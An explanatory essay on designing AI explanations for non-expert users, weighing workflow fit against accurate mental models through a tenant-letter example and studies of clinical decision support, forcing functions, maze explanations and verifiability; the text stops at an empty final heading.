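# Explaining AI to non-expert users: fitting the task or building an accurate picture of the system

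## Two aims for explaining AI to people who are not experts

Explainable AI is the part of computer science and interface design that tries to make AI outputs understandable to the people who act on them. Much of the research comes from people who build models. In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) point out that the methods follow researchers' intuitions about what a good explanation is, while the demand often comes from lay users, who know little about AI but have firm ideas of what counts as a reason in a field they know.

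A non-expert user, or lay user, is someone who uses an AI system without training in how such systems work. That person may be an expert in another field, such as medicine. Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan (2020), in *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI*, use a narrower category, "AI novices", for people who use AI products in daily life, and put experts in other fields in a separate group with data analysts. The wider definition is more useful here because doctors do not learn from their medical training how a model arrived at its output.

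Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot to draft a letter demanding the return of a deposit. The draft gives the landlord 21 days to pay, and the tenant has to decide whether to send it.

One design puts the note "21 days: clause 9 of your lease" beside that sentence. The tenant reads it in two seconds and carries on. This design aims for workflow fit, the degree to which an explanation appears where and when the user already works, without extra steps.

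Another design opens a panel that lets the tenant question the system. The tenant removes the lease, asks for the letter again, and sees that the new draft still includes a deadline, now 30 days, with no source. The panel also shows earlier letters with wrong deadlines and a notice that last month's update changed how the system reads attachments. After ten minutes, the tenant knows that deadlines copied from an attached document are usually right and that others are often made up. The tenant has learned part of the system's error boundary, the line between inputs it handles correctly and those it gets wrong. The panel is meant to give the tenant an accurate mental model, the picture of a system that a person uses to predict what it will do.

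The two aims can conflict. A month later the tenant writes to an electricity supplier and attaches nothing. A tenant who has read only the margin note may have concluded that the system looks deadlines up, and so sends a wrong one. Accepting a wrong AI output is called overreliance, and here a quick, true explanation helped to cause it. Opening the panel would have prevented the mistake, but people with a letter to send may not open it. Relying on the margin note alone harms calibration, the match between what a person expects of a system and what it does, while reading the panel takes more time.

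Language models offer more material for either design. Many models write intermediate text before they answer. This text, or a summary of it shown to the user, is called a reasoning trace. Activations are the numbers inside a neural network while it processes an input, and researchers can translate some of them into words or charts. Neither is automatically an explanation. Even the margin note could mislead. If the model produced "21 days" from patterns learned in training and the interface then searched the lease for a matching clause, the note would cite the lease correctly but misrepresent how the system reached its answer. Faithfulness is the term for whether an explanation reports what actually produced the output.

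Designers of real products can meet the same conflict within a single product. Liao and her co-authors interviewed 20 design and user-experience practitioners at IBM. One of them, who worked on a medical imaging system, said that any chance to give doctors more explainability "comes at the cost of the seamless integration", and that nothing mattered more to the doctors' happiness than an unbroken workflow. The same practitioner also gave a reason to accept the disruption: a product team has to be able to tell users "we know this fails in this way". These are designers' reports of what doctors want, all from one company, and the study did not measure doctors' speed or errors.

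For the interviews, Liao and colleagues wrote nine groups of questions that users might ask an AI system. In the tenant's case, the questions would include why the answer is 21 days, why it isn't 30, what would change if the lease were missing, what data the system learned from, and how often it is wrong. A margin note answers one of these questions, chosen by the designer. Another informant observed that questions about data and outputs come up mostly when people start using a system and less in daily work. If that holds generally, part of the conflict is about timing, since spending ten minutes in a panel is less of a burden on the first day than in the middle of the hundredth case.

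### What people carry in their heads

For *Some Observations on Mental Models* (1983), the psychologist Donald Norman watched people think aloud as they solved arithmetic problems on pocket calculators. All of them had reasonable experience with the machines, but they still pressed the clear key several times between problems, even on calculators that did not need clearing. One woman wrote down partial results because she was afraid of wiping the memory.

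Norman concluded from these and similar observations that mental models are incomplete and unstable, and that people forget details they have not used for a while, mix up the rules of similar devices, and can "run" a model in their heads only to a limited extent. Yet the habit of pressing the clear key an extra time made sense, because one rule worked on every calculator and an extra press took less effort than remembering which machine needed it. On this account, a mental model has to work, but it does not have to be technically accurate and usually isn't.

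The question panel therefore cannot give anyone a complete picture of a language model. People will forget what they learn from it, or it will go out of date when the developer changes the system. A realistic aim is a picture that is accurate wherever a wrong prediction about the model would cause harm.

A functional mental model is knowing what a system does and how to use it, while a structural mental model is knowing how it works inside. The tenant who knows that attaching the lease yields the right deadline has a functional model. A structural model would include the fact that the AI generates text from patterns it learned in training, and that the lease is more text for it to work from. According to UC Irvine's short summary *Mental models*, functional models are good for everyday use and structural models for breakdowns, but structural models are hard to acquire from use alone. Experiments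 since the 1980s have found that knowing how a system works inside can improve performance. But an accurate mental model need not be structural. The tenant who removed the lease and watched the deadline change found part of the error boundary without learning how the AI works inside.

Gaps in a functional model can do more harm now that AI systems act on people's files and accounts. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a research workshop proposal by Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), gives the example of a programmer who believes that a coding agent cannot read the files listed in a .gitignore. That list sets which files are left out by Git, a program that tracks versions of code. The agent may still read them, and the programmer could end up sending sensitive data to an outside company. As in the calculator example, the programmer seems to have carried a rule over from one tool to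 a similar one, but here the result is too little caution rather than too much.

### Seamless and seamful design

Well before chatbots, interface designers were arguing about how much of a system to show users. In *The World is Not a Desktop*, Weiser (1993), a computer scientist at Xerox PARC, wrote that "a good tool is an invisible tool". His example was eyeglasses, whose wearers look at the world and not at the glasses. He was describing ubiquitous computing, in which each person uses so many small computers in their surroundings that they could hardly attend to them all.

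Weiser praised invisibility without wanting to hide everything. In the slides of a talk a year later, he repeated that praise but listed "seamless" among misleading concepts (Weiser, 1994). Chalmers and MacColl, in *Seamful and Seamless Design in Ubiquitous Computing* (2003), explain how the two positions fit together. To Weiser, making tools seamless meant reducing them all to their lowest common denominator. He preferred "beautiful seams". In his example, a paint program and a text editor were joined so that a user could brush over some characters, search and replace the brushed ones, and then paint on the result. Each program remained distinct, and the user could still attend to the picture.

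Seamless design hides a system's workings and limits to make it easier to use, while seamful design reveals selected ones so that users can act on them. Mobile phones do both. A phone shows signal strength as a row of bars, so a caller who sees one bar can walk to the window. It hides the moment when one cell of the network hands the call to the next, because hardly anyone needs to know, though some phones could display the current cell. Chalmers and MacColl described a continuum between the two approaches and did not think that seams were always good. They criticised their own work for sitting at the wrong point on that continuum.

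That work was a system for shared museum visits, in which one visitor walked through the room with a handheld computer while others joined through virtual reality or the web. Ultrasonic sensors located the walking visitor to within about 0.5 metres 50% of the time and 1.83 metres 95% of the time. The map still showed that visitor as a precise point, which sometimes jumped by up to two metres, and people had trouble working out what their companion was looking at. The designers later decided that a blurred area might have worked better.

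They also set out four policies for presenting uncertain information, and these carry over to the tenant's letter without much strain:

- A pessimistic interface shows only what it knows to be correct, so it would leave out any deadline without a source.
- An optimistic one shows everything as if it were correct.
- A cautious one displays the uncertainty, for instance by marking "30 days" as unsupported.
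- An opportunistic one makes use of the uncertainty, perhaps by leaving a blank that the tenant has to fill in.

The ordinary chat window is close to the optimistic policy. It presents a reply as one finished block, as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues point out in *PatchLens* (2026), although the model runs again for every token (a word or piece of a word). *Sensible AI* (2022), however, argues that effortless design can engage people's automatic reasoning, so that they use outputs without enough deliberation. It suggests prompting a doctor who is viewing a predicted diagnosis to look at similar cases with different diagnoses. The prompt would work by interrupting the doctor, which the doctors in the IBM interviews reportedly disliked.

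Inman and Ribes, two researchers who traced this debate, objected to treating the two sides as rivals. They define seamless design as stressing clarity, simplicity and consistency, and seamful design as stressing configurability and the "revelation of complexity, ambiguity, or inconsistency" (quoted in Hengesbach, 2022, *Undoing Seamlessness*). A designer can want all of these. No system reveals everything, so the question, according to Lincroft and colleagues, is which boundaries to open and which to leave closed. Ehsan and colleagues later applied the idea of seams to AI, using the term for mismatches between a system's design assumptions and the place where it is used.

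Inman and Ribes's objection seems right, since both of the tenant's designs show some things and hide others. The margin note also reveals a seam, between the draft and the lease, and the panel hides nearly all of the model. But the conflict remains, because every seam on the screen takes some of the tenant's limited attention.

### How to tell whether an explanation worked

The survey by Mohseni and colleagues lists the results by which researchers judge explanations: users' mental models, trust and reliance, satisfaction, the performance of human and machine together, and computational checks. Four measures matter most for comparing the tenant's two designs: how well people predict the system's outputs, how many of its errors they catch, how long the task takes, and how satisfied they are.

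Researchers usually test a user's mental model by asking the user to predict what the system will do. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a literature review for the US defence research agency DARPA, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) recommend following this test with interviews. They also recommend evaluating the person and the machine together, since an accurate AI and a well-informed user can still perform poorly as a pair. All such tests are indirect. Norman wrote the system as *t* and the user's mental model of it as M(*t*), and pointed out that a researcher only has a conceptualisation of that model, C(M(*t*)). That conceptualisation depends on the method used. Sanchez and colleagues note that interviews, drawings and prediction tests rest on different assumptions about what a mental model is, which makes their results hard to compare.

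The measures can also disagree outright. Take two tenants, one used to the margin note and one used to the panel, and give each of them ten requests for letters. The system will get the deadline wrong in two of the ten. Before each draft appears, the tenant predicts whether its deadline will be right, and afterwards checks only the doubtful ones. The first tenant trusts every draft. The second doubts five, including the two bad ones. With invented but plausible figures for time and satisfaction, the results look like this:

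| Measure | Margin note | Question panel |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Wrong deadlines caught | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Time for ten letters | 10 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Satisfaction (out of 7) | 6 | 4 |

The margin note does better on three measures, including the one meant to test understanding. This is because the system is right 80% of the time, so a person who trusts it blindly scores 80% on prediction. A tenant who has never noticed an error also has little reason to be dissatisfied.

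Hamid, Dodge and colleagues found something similar in *Loss in Value* (2025). They asked 69 people with no background in AI to predict the moves of a program that played an enlarged form of tic-tac-toe. Thirty-four saw the original explanations and 35 saw a revised set, which included a list of the program's top five candidate moves. More than a third of the second group said the list was useful, and it did help when the latest move had not changed the game much. When the latest move had changed the game markedly, the list was out of date. On three such tasks, people who had seen the list wrongly picked one of the old top five significantly more often than people who had not.

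The researchers could see this because of how they scored the predictions. The program gave each square a score, its estimated chance of winning minus its chance of losing, and the error of a prediction was

error = | score of the program's square − score of the predicted square |

If the program chose a square worth 40, a guess of a square worth 38 had an error of 2, and a guess of one worth −10 had an error of 50. Right-or-wrong marking counts both guesses as wrong. It showed a visible difference between the groups on one of the 17 tasks, while the graded score showed differences on six.

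## Predictions placed in the slides of a heart-pump meeting

Decision support tools are programs that suggest a diagnosis or treatment, or predict how a patient will fare. *Unremarkable AI* (Yang, Steinfeld and Zimmerman, 2019) reports that almost all such tools had failed in moving from the laboratory to the clinic over the previous 30 years. Clinicians rarely used them, and healthcare researchers who studied the failures mostly blamed poor fit with clinical work rather than bad predictions.

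Laboratory studies tend to miss this problem because researchers take doctors away from their ordinary work, give them a prototype built for one decision and ask what they think of it. On a ward, the doctor has to notice that a case is hard, walk to a computer, open a program separate from the patient's record and then be willing to believe the result. The complaint has persisted. *The Impact of Digitalization on European General Practice*, a 2026 review, covered seven studies of AI or decision support. Six found that family doctors considered the tools useful, but none found that they considered them easy to use.

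Yang and colleagues worked on the decision of whether to implant a ventricular assist device, a pump that takes over part of the work of a failing heart. For many patients who can't have a transplant, the pump is the only chance of a longer life. But many die soon after the operation, so a forecast of how a patient would do afterwards ought to be valuable. An earlier field study at three heart-pump programmes had found, however, that doctors felt no need for one, because they regarded most patients as textbook cases. The senior cardiologists and surgeons who made the decision did so on ward rounds and in hallways, seldom near a computer. They left the computers to nurse practitioners, social workers and coordinators. A better explanation on a separate screen would have changed nothing, because the doctors it was meant for would never have opened it.

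### The meeting and the slide

The team wanted senior doctors to come across the prediction during their normal work, and wanted it to slow them down only when it differed from their own judgment. The word "unremarkable" comes from Tolmie and colleagues, who argued in 2002 that home technology should fit people's routines so closely that using it seems natural. The idea is close to Weiser's invisible tool.

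They chose to show the predictions at the regular meeting where the whole heart-pump team discusses its patients. Most of the clinicians involved in the decision attend, and a computer is already running. Such meetings are also common, so a design that worked here might work elsewhere. US rules require heart-pump centres to involve several disciplines in patient care, and transplant teams hold similar meetings.

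The tool was a slide generator, designed to take a patient's details from the hospital's electronic records and fill in a slide that staff could project or print. Demographic details and links to the social and financial evaluations went on the left, and test results, sorted by category, went in the middle. The top right corner had a small line chart of the patient's predicted chance of survival with a pump, next to a summary of the patient's history. The slide also listed the most likely causes of death, such as kidney failure or failure of the right side of the heart. Staff had a reason to use the generator even if they didn't care about the forecast, because preparing slides was tedious and unbilled work.

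The slide included no advice on whether to operate, and no information about where the model came from, how well it had been tested, or which facts about the patient had produced the forecast.

They expected that when the chart matched the doctors' own view, as it usually would, the doctors could glance at it, move on and perhaps come to trust it a little more. If it didn't match, everyone in the room would see the conflict, and the senior physician would be under some pressure to explain the decision. A nurse or resident who disagreed could point to the chart without having to claim to know better than the surgeon.

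### What three hospitals made of it

The team could test much less than this. None of the three participating US hospitals would allow slides about patients they were then considering, because a forecast might influence a life-or-death decision. Instead, two collaborating clinicians invented patients using parts of old cases, and a prototype model produced the forecasts. The researchers interviewed nine cardiologists and surgeons and eight mid-level clinicians, such as nurse practitioners, for at least an hour each. They also interviewed six physicians from other fields, who described similar meetings for other last-resort treatments. At two of the hospitals, a cooperating physician presented the slide at the team meeting.

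Nobody in the heart-pump teams objected to having a prediction in the meeting. A senior doctor valued it for the number of cases behind it, since a doctor's own judgement means "looking at 100 and overweighting the last three I saw". The mid-level staff were also keen, because they dealt with the patients who did badly after the operation, often doubted that physicians listened to them, and wanted something visible to point to. One nurse practitioner imagined using it to say, "Let's slow down a bit here."

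At one hospital, a nurse practitioner had already tried something similar, typing each patient's data into a well-tested risk model and showing the result at the meeting. The team gave this up after a year, when two journal articles reported that the model's predictions were badly off. Four other models in the same hospital's records system went unused because each required someone to enter all the data by hand, which is good support for generating the slide automatically. The abandoned model also suggests that fitting the task isn't enough to keep a prediction in use once doctors stop trusting it.

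The room also affected who could see the slides. At another hospital, the team met around a 40-seat table with a small projector at one end. Physicians sat near the screen, nurses in the middle and social workers farthest away, where they couldn't read it and relied on thick printouts. Only the people at the head of the table spoke. A chart in the corner of that screen would have been least visible to the people the designers hoped would point to it.

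When the cooperating physicians presented the invented patients, a long silence followed. Clinicians said that they couldn't judge a person from numbers on a page, and they read the same forecast in opposite ways. Some took it to mean that a pump was futile, others that the surgeons should operate at once, and a few thought that every candidate's chart would look like this. Then they began to question the forecast itself:

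- Had clinical trials validated the model, preferably with patients from their own hospital? When they heard that none had, some clinicians felt that the researchers were wasting their time.
- Did it assume that the doctors would do their best for the patient? A physician expects to change the outcome through treatment, and wanted to know which of the risks were open to change.
- When was "now"? The sample slide gave a life expectancy of 21 days if surgeons implanted the pump now. No one would operate on the day of the meeting, so clinicians wondered what the figure meant for a later date and whether they could simply wait.
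- Was this a prediction about one patient or an average over many? Most took it for an average, and some thought it unethical to apply an average to an individual.

The clinicians wanted to know what was driving the risk, but a model can use a feature that is associated with death without causing it, just as umbrellas help to predict rain although removing them won't stop it. The clinicians agreed that this distinction was essential, yet they seemed to assume that any proper model would show only causes. If the team had simply added a list of the most influential features to the slide, some doctors might have tried to treat features that don't cause death.

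Yang and colleagues think people questioned the software so much partly because the patients were invented, which left no real person to discuss. That is a plausible explanation for the silence, but it explains less well why experts misread "now" or expected a predictive model to identify causes. The corner of a slide was a good place to get a prediction seen, but it left doctors without a functional mental model of the number.

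The study did not measure how accurate decisions were, how long they took or what happened to patients. It also couldn't test the central idea that a conflicting forecast would slow a meeting down, because it involved no real decisions.

### How noticeable a prediction should be

The open problem is what the authors call the right level of unremarkableness. If a prediction is too easy to overlook, it changes nothing, and even one that doctors notice may only reassure them. In a 2021 test reported in *Clinician Preimplementation Perspectives of a Decision-Support Tool*, seven heart-rhythm specialists reviewed five past cases with a tool that predicted dangerous arrhythmias. The tool increased their confidence and cut the time they spent looking for information, but it did not change what they did.

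A prediction can also get too much weight. Some surgeons told Yang's team that meetings about certain heart operations had come to focus on an official risk model, which is used to rate surgeons. Heart-pump surgeons already watched their own ratio of actual to expected deaths. One said that after a run of bad results in high-risk patients, the team had to take some safer cases before it could accept another high-risk patient. If nobody at a heart-pump meeting questions the forecast, a wrong one could determine whether a patient gets a pump.

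Another weakness of the slide, which the paper doesn't dwell on, is that the chart looks the same whether or not the prediction fits the doctors' plans, because the software has no record of those plans. Someone in the room has to notice any conflict and have the nerve to raise it.

Finding the right level by experiment is also hard. The clinicians would not seriously discuss a model's forecasts until it had been validated on new patients, but a trial on new patients needs a design that people already have reason to think works.

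### Before or after the decision

Emergency teams, unlike the people in a heart-pump meeting, have very little time to think, and when advice appears may matter more to them than where it appears on the screen. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, gave 35 surgeons, physicians and other providers 12 simulated cases of injured children, based on real ones. Participants had roughly two minutes per case to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion, brain surgery or other urgent treatment. Three cases had no AI support. Three had a display that collected the findings and highlighted abnormal ones as a voice read them out. The other six had the same display, but after the voice stopped, it also showed a risk estimate and a recommendation for each of the two main treatments. The researchers simulated the AI and made a quarter of its recommendations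 wrong.

With recommendations, the odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times the odds without support. Showing findings alone brought no clear improvement, though the difference between the two displays was also small enough to be due to chance. Neither display made people slower.

The timing of participants' answers makes these results harder to interpret. Participants often chose an answer before hearing the physical examination findings. In 134 of the 408 decisions that were supposed to come with a recommendation, they answered and moved on to the next case before it appeared. When a correct recommendation appeared in time, participants changed a wrong answer to the right one 15 times and kept a wrong answer 51 times. A wrong recommendation led them to abandon a right answer only twice.

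It is therefore hard to credit the recommendations with the whole gain. In the cases that had them, the answers people settled on before the recommendation appeared were correct 64% of the time, compared with 55% for the other display, even though the two displays worked the same way up to that point. Some of this difference may be due to chance, and some to the early count leaving out people who changed their minds late.

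Mastrianni and colleagues describe a trade-off between accuracy and time. An early recommendation can still influence the team but is based on little information, and by the time more is available, the team has already decided. Heart-pump doctors may face a slower version of the same problem. The importance of the team meeting varied between Yang's three hospitals, and senior doctors also made decisions outside it. The chart in the corner of the slide comes too late for cases they have already settled privately on the ward.

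Intensive-care staff in Bristol were wary of software that recommends actions. Clark, Wragg and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems*, interviewed seven doctors and nurses in groups about decisions such as when a patient can leave intensive care. One doctor was "really uncomfortable being recommended an action by the system" and would rather see the data and decide. Another said that a system that kept declaring patients fit to leave would be trusted less than one that listed the factors in favour. Another concern was that a doctor shown three options might never think of a fourth.

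They wanted all this in the systems they already looked at on ward rounds, with a short summary first and more detail on request. That is a sensible way to combine the two designs from the tenant's letter, with something like the margin note as the summary and the panel as the detail.

The Bristol staff stated these preferences in two sessions of about 35 minutes, with no consultants present and no working system to try. In the trauma experiment, the display closest to what they asked for was the one without a clear benefit. But deciding on a transfusion in two minutes is very different from planning a discharge over a day, so the experiment is weak evidence against those preferences. The heart-pump slide falls between these two cases. It gave a forecast and no instruction, and its users still asked for the factors behind the forecast.

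### Background checks in Kenyan clinics

The fullest evidence on placement comes from a tool in daily use at Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a supervised internship, see most of its patients. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of the tool, AI Consult. In the first, clinicians had to press a button to get feedback from a language model, and did so in only about 60% of visits. The second version, introduced in January 2025, runs in the background. Each time a clinician finishes an important field in the patient's record and moves on, OpenAI's GPT-4o checks the notes so far and returns a colour, a reason for it and an action to consider. Green appears as a tick. Yellow appears as a bell that the clinician can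 open or leave alone. Red appears as a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but they can still ignore the advice.

This comes much closer to slowing people down only when necessary, because the software can compare its advice with what the clinician has written. Penda still needed several attempts to get the timing right. It first tried running the check when a patient left for the laboratory or the pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Without the green tick, clinicians waited in case an alert was coming. Penda preferred GPT-4o to models that reason for longer before answering, because slow advice arrived too late to use.

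Even so, good placement did little at first. Penda measured the share of visits in which the last check of some part of the record was still red. It also ran the same checks invisibly for clinicians without the tool. At the start, the share was 35–40% in both groups. Managers then made the software faster, sent respected colleagues to coach the others, and showed each clinician how they ranked among their peers. The share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the rest. Penda also coached clinicians who wrote their notes after the visit to write them during it, so the workflow partly had to change to fit the tool.

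Physicians who didn't know which clinicians had AI Consult rated a sample of the visits. After the first month, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. During the first month, the reductions were 6% and 4%, too small to distinguish from chance. The raters worked from written records and agreed with each other only modestly about what counted as an error. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

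Clinicians with the tool also began to trigger fewer red alerts in the first place, down from 45% of visits to 35%. Korom and colleagues think the clinicians were learning from the tool to avoid common mistakes. They may also have been learning what triggers an alert, such as missing vital signs, which Penda had instructed the model to flag. Either way, the clinicians seem to have learned something lasting from brief notes that appeared while they worked.

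A randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), then tested whether the tool helped patients. It followed 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers, about half of whom had the tool. Expert reviewers were more likely to approve of the diagnoses and treatment plans of officers who had it, and the median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with AI Consult and 2.0% without. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were somewhat lower with the tool, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Failures were rarer than expected, so the trial can't rule out a modest benefit, though a large one is unlikely.

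A clinician named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that without the tool she would have sent home a child who turned out to need a specialist and perhaps surgery.

The trial's experts also reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts. They judged 918 to be mostly or entirely safe and appropriate, yet clinicians followed the advice in full only 195 times and disregarded it 232 times. The experts thought the clinicians' responses were justified in just 284 cases, so ignoring good alerts was probably a bigger problem in these clinics than overreliance. Still, a clinician who followed every alert would have acted on 42 that were to some degree unsafe or inappropriate. Because the tool gave a reason with every alert, the trial can't show whether the reasons helped anyone tell the bad alerts from the good.

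## Explanations shown beside an answer

Unlike the Kenyan trial, a laboratory experiment can separate the effect of an AI's explanations from the effect of its answers. Researchers give one group the answers alone and another group the same answers with explanations, and they decide beforehand which answers will be wrong. If explanations work as designers hope, the group shown explanations will reject more of the wrong answers without rejecting more of the right ones.

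The most common design shows the reasons next to the answer. It fits the task well because users don't have to open a panel or ask a question to see them. In most experiments, however, people haven't noticed the bad reasons that are supposed to accompany bad answers and serve as a warning.

### Making people think before they see the answer

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suspected that people rarely read explanations closely. They thought people instead form a general impression of how competent a system is, and that the mere presence of an explanation improves that impression. As a remedy, they borrowed cognitive forcing functions from medicine, where devices such as checklists and compulsory pauses interrupt a doctor's first, automatic judgement.

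Their 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals. In each meal they had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something similar in flavour that had less, choosing from about ten options each time. A simulated AI made suggestions. In a quarter of the meals it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing an ingredient that had little.

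Some participants saw the suggestion and its explanation straight away. The explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised and gave the carbohydrate saving and flavour similarity for each of the four best replacements. Others used one of three forcing designs. They had to press a button to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice first and then decide whether to change it. For comparison, some worked without AI.

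When the AI was wrong about which ingredient to remove, people who saw its suggestion straight away agreed with it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people using the forcing designs. The share who picked the right ingredient was 8% without the forcing designs and 27% with them. People with no AI picked the right ingredient in 49% of the same meals, so the forcing designs recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong suggestions.

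Forcing also failed to improve results overall. Across all the meals, people found the right ingredient 56% of the time with plain explanations and 57% with forcing, compared with 42% without help. The averages imply that people's success with correct suggestions fell from roughly 72% to 67% under forcing, which offset their gains on the wrong ones. A button or a pause makes people more doubtful in general but doesn't help them tell which suggestions are wrong.

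The paper also reports, on limited evidence, that people disliked the designs that worked best. Participants found the forcing designs more complex. Their average ratings for trust and for wanting to use the system often were slightly lower, but not by enough to rule out chance. The claim rests mainly on correlations showing that people who liked and trusted a design less tended to do better when the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues also split the participants by how much they said they enjoyed hard thinking. The half who enjoyed it more got the larger benefit on the full task but liked the forcing designs significantly less than the plain explanations.

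Whether or not users like it, a 30-second wait would be unsuitable for much real work, including in Penda's clinics. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using these interruptions only in the few cases where they are likely to improve the decision, but a system would first have to predict which cases those are.

### The effort of checking and its reward

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argued that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they stand to gain from it, mostly without being aware of it. They doubted that overreliance is simply how human minds work. On this account, explanations failed to reduce overreliance in earlier experiments because they saved no effort. If an AI explains its estimate of the calories in a meal by listing calories for each ingredient, checking the list takes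 about as much work as estimating the total from scratch.

To test this, they ran five studies with 731 people, using mazes so that they could vary the effort the task required. Each maze had four marked exits, only one of which connected to the start. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path from the start to that exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

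In mazes of 10 by 10 squares, people accepted wrong exits equally often with and without the highlighted path. There was no clear difference in 25 by 25 mazes either. In 50 by 50 mazes, the path reduced overreliance. Solving a maze of that size alone takes a long time, but checking whether a highlighted path crosses a wall is quick.

In the second study, participants read the path as a list of directions beside the maze, such as "left, up, right, up". They accepted more wrong exits than people who saw the highlighted path, and about as many as people who had no explanation. The list gave the same information as the highlighted path, but to use it participants had to trace each direction onto the maze. In a small follow-up, the researchers turned the highlighted path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit.

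The reward mattered too. People accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned 1 cent. A rough sum shows why. Suppose that an AI is wrong one time in five and that checking always leads to the right answer. Then

expected gain from checking = 0.2 × reward

which comes to 10 cents with the larger bonus and a fifth of a cent with the smaller. The basic pay was $4 for about 20 minutes, or 20 cents a minute. At that rate, the larger bonus justifies 30 seconds of checking and the smaller one less than a second. A glance at a highlighted line fits into 30 seconds, but tracing a long list of directions may not. Nobody in the study is likely to have done this arithmetic, but their behaviour moved in the direction it predicts.

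The last study measured how much participants valued the explanations by letting them choose between 100 credits for a maze with only the AI's answer and fewer credits for one with an explanation. They were willing to give up about 19 credits more for the highlighted path than for the written explanation.

This account also offers another way to understand the forcing designs. A compulsory wait makes it less convenient to accept the answer, while a good explanation makes the answer easier to check. Explanations are more attractive because they don't slow anyone down, but mazes suit them unusually well. Vasconcelos and colleagues made sure that every wrong answer came with a visible break in the path, and they point out that real systems don't supply such ideal explanations.

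### What makes an answer checkable

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, generalised the maze result. They argue that an explanation helps someone make a decision to the extent that it lets them check whether the answer is correct. They compare the maze to problems in computer science that are slow to solve but quick to check, such as colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. Finding such a colouring may take an enormous search, but checking one only requires looking at each connection once.

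Most explanations of AI outputs instead describe what influenced the system, often by highlighting the words or facts that carried the most weight. Whether that helps depends on the question. If an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace, the reader can check the answer without reading further. But suppose an AI labels a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. Those words may have produced the label, but the review goes on to call the film terrible, and the reader has to read all of it to find that out.

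To support the rule, Fok and Weld reviewed earlier experiments covering 29 decision tasks, looking for cases in which a person and an AI together did better than either one alone. This did not happen in 21 of the tasks. In three others it happened even when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, so the explanations may have added nothing. Explanations seemed to make the difference in the remaining five tasks, including the mazes, and those were the only five in which the explanation let people check the answer. The division may look neater than it is, because Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves after the results were published, and they say checkability is a matter of degree.

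Suppose this time that the draft of the tenant's letter gives the landlord 21 days to return the deposit, but clause 9 of the lease gives 14. One version of the margin note quotes the clause: "The Landlord shall return the deposit within 14 days." The tenant compares the two numbers and finds the mistake in a couple of seconds.

Another version of the note says that three weeks is a fair deadline because the landlord needs time to inspect the flat, get a price for any repairs and arrange a bank transfer. The answer is still wrong, but the reasons are sensible and consistent with 21 days. To catch the mistake, the tenant would have to distrust the note, open the lease and find the right clause, so the explanation would save no work. A note that only names clause 9, like the one in the original design, falls in between, because it shows the tenant where to look but the tenant still has to check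 the lease.

The note with the reasons could even be the more faithful of the two, if the model did arrive at 21 days by considering inspections and bank transfers. Fok and Weld accept this, arguing that for a single decision, being able to check the answer matters more than knowing how the system reached it. They add that faithful explanations may help people build a better picture of a system's abilities over time. The two aims conflict again here, since the tenant could use the quotation to get this letter right without learning anything about the next one.

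An explanation can also help people reject a wrong answer without helping them find the right one. If the AI's path goes through a wall, the person can see that the route doesn't work, but they still have to solve the maze to find the right exit. The quoted clause is more useful because it shows both that the deadline is wrong and what the correct one is. Fok and Weld describe a harder variant, in which the question is which of three exits is nearest to the start. Seeing a path to the AI's choice would help little, because another exit might be closer. They predict that people would do well only if they saw the shortest paths to all three.

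Checking an explanation also takes knowledge. In the meal experiment, the AI went wrong because it overlooked the main source of carbohydrate, so that ingredient was missing from the list in the explanation. In principle, people could have caught the mistake by comparing the list with the photograph. But about half of those working without an AI couldn't identify the ingredient either, so its absence from the list wouldn't have alerted them to the mistake.

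If checking were perfect, even a poor AI would be worth having. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy and *h* the accuracy of the person working alone. Someone who accepts every right answer, and solves the problem alone whenever the AI is wrong, can expect to score

*a* + (1 − *a*) × *h*

In Fok and Weld's example, an AI that is right only 10% of the time raises one person's accuracy from 80% to 82% and another's from 50% to 55%.

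They use the same example to question how researchers judge reliance. Both of these people rely on the AI appropriately, yet one of them is wrong almost half the time. Counting accepted errors can also mislead, because it judges each decision by an outcome that nobody knew in advance. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999%, deferring to the AI is good policy, even in the rare case when it is wrong. Fok and Weld prefer to judge reliance by whether people defer when the AI is more likely to be right than they are. By that standard, the people in the meal experiment relied on the AI too little as well as too much. Accepting every suggestion about what to remove would have made them right 75% of the time, compared with the 57% they achieved with the forcing designs.

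### Fluent reasons for a wrong answer

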